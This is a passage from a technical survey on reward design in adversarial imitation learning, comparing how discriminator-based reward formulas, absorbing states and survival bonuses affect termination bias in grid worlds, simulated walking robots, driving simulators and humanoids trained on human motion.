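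The same issue affects methods that learn the critic directly from demonstrations, without a separate reward network. *LS-IQ* (2023) showed that IQ-Learn, an earlier method of this type, assumed a value of zero after termination and so didn't penalize bad endings enough. LS-IQ learns that value instead, and *RAPID* (2025) uses this approach to train drones to fly among obstacles.

### When an episode can end in several ways

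Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state makes all endings look alike. They tested this in five grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates, each over 60 test episodes.

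| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral reward | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The 26 percent in GoToDoor is about what an agent would score by opening a door at random. Suppose the absorbing state earns 0.5 per step because the expert always ends up there. At γ = 0.99, opening any door then earns about 50 points in later rewards, so losing 2 or 3 points for choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A designer could give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, but the training code would have to distinguish between the endings.

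The DoorKey result complicates this explanation, because that task has only one ending and the absorbing reward still failed in 17 percent of episodes. Jena and colleagues had rebuilt the method around PPO, which, unlike the original, doesn't reuse old data, and they report that their version learned slowly. Some of the failures in the other three tasks may have the same cause. The objection also matters less for a walking robot whose only termination is a fall.

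### Why the neutral reward is not neutral for a beginner

Jena and colleagues argue that the neutral reward removes both biases. They imagine an ideal discriminator that gives R for each expert action and −R for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Alternating would return −R + γR − γ²R + …, or about −0.5R, so finishing is better. If wrong actions earned 0 instead, as they nearly do with −log(1 − D), alternating would return about 50R at γ = 0.99.

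For termination bias, they compare the expert with an agent that copies it until the last step and then ends the episode the wrong way. The agent earns −R on that step while the expert earns R, so the agent does worse. But this comparison assumes the agent can already imitate nearly every step. An agent early in training gets −R on most steps, so it can increase its total reward by ending the episode sooner.

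With an ideal discriminator, the learner's average neutral reward is never above zero. Let p be the share of the expert's steps that consist of a given motion, and q the learner's share. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of data from both, the ideal D is p/(p + q), and the neutral reward simplifies to log(p/q). Its average over the learner's steps is the sum of q log(p/q) over all motions. Since log x is at most x − 1, this sum is at most the sum of (p − q), which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1.

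Suppose the expert strides on 90 percent of its steps and stumbles on 10 percent, while the learner does each half the time. A stride earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and a stumble earns log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the learner averages −0.51 per step. This average is negative unless the learner matches the expert exactly, so until then continuing earns less on average than the zero reward that follows a fall.

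Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested the formulas on robots, using GAIL with PPO and five expert episodes. The scores are normalized, with 1 roughly matching the expert:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
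| e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 |

Every reward formula works on HalfCheetah, which has no fall condition. On the three robots that can fall, the neutral reward fails as completely as log D. But on BipedalWalker, another two-legged robot, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3.

Jena and colleagues could not have seen this weakness in their five grid worlds, because success ended the episode in all of them. A slight bias toward ending episodes early helps in such tasks, and *DERAIL* warns about this kind of match between bias and task.

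The last row of Wang's table shows that a positive reward can also be too large. The reward e^D is at least 1 per step, however bad the imitation, and at most 2.72. Wang suspects that this minimum harms early learning. It works like an alive bonus that is large compared with what the robot can gain by imitating better, as with the Walker2D that balanced but never took a step.

### Adding a constant to a learned reward

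Simulated cars have the same problem as the walkers. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) used the neutral reward to train cars to imitate recorded traffic. Episodes ended after a collision or when a car left the road. They report that the average reward is typically negative because the discriminator usually classifies correctly, so the cars often learn to end the episode as fast as possible.

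Their earlier remedy was to add 5 to the reward at every step. But a better discriminator produces lower rewards, so the same constant does less to discourage crashes. The new version recalculates the constant in each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. With one of their older models, this reduced the collision rate from 1.09 to 0.67 percent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 percent on another. But on the second dataset, the simulated cars ended up slightly farther from where the real cars had gone (9.05 meters instead of 8.51).

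The added constant acts as an alive bonus because episodes can terminate. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe it as leaving the best behavior unchanged with respect to the discriminator, which would be true if episodes never terminated. In their tests, a higher target made the cars more robust, but past a certain point the cars imitated real traffic less accurately. The best targets were 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other. At their discount factor of 0.95, a car that earns those averages indefinitely would lose 180 or 660 points by crashing. The designers no longer weight individual penalties, but they still have to choose how much to reward survival.

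### Humanoids that learn from human motion

Several recent humanoid projects use adversarial motion priors (AMP), which reward a robot for moving in the style of a set of recordings without following any one of them step by step. *Humanoid Dodgeball*, which trains a humanoid to dodge using 90 recordings of evasive human motion, gives the usual formula:

reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

Here D is a score instead of a probability, with a target of 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the learner's. The reward is 1 at a score of 1, 0.75 at 0 and 0 at −1. Below −1, the expression inside the brackets is negative, and the formula replaces it with zero, much as legged_gym does with its total reward. Because the style reward in *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) is never negative, it can't give the robot a reason to fall. This benefit may be partly a side effect, since *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic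 for Imitation Learning* (2025) gives stable learning as the reason for keeping the AMP reward between 0 and 1.

This protection covers only the style reward. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) adds the style reward to a task reward that penalizes energy use, so the total can be negative when the robot moves badly. The task reward also penalizes falling. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a humanoid on human motion data, adds a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total positive.

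*MimicKit* (Peng, 2025) is a framework for training humanoids with AMP and related methods. It labels the end of each episode as a failure, a success or a time-out, so a designer can penalize falls, reward successes and bootstrap at time-outs. A single absorbing state does not distinguish between these endings. However, the designer has to set the penalty and bonus by hand, whereas *AGILE* derives the value of a fall from the critic.
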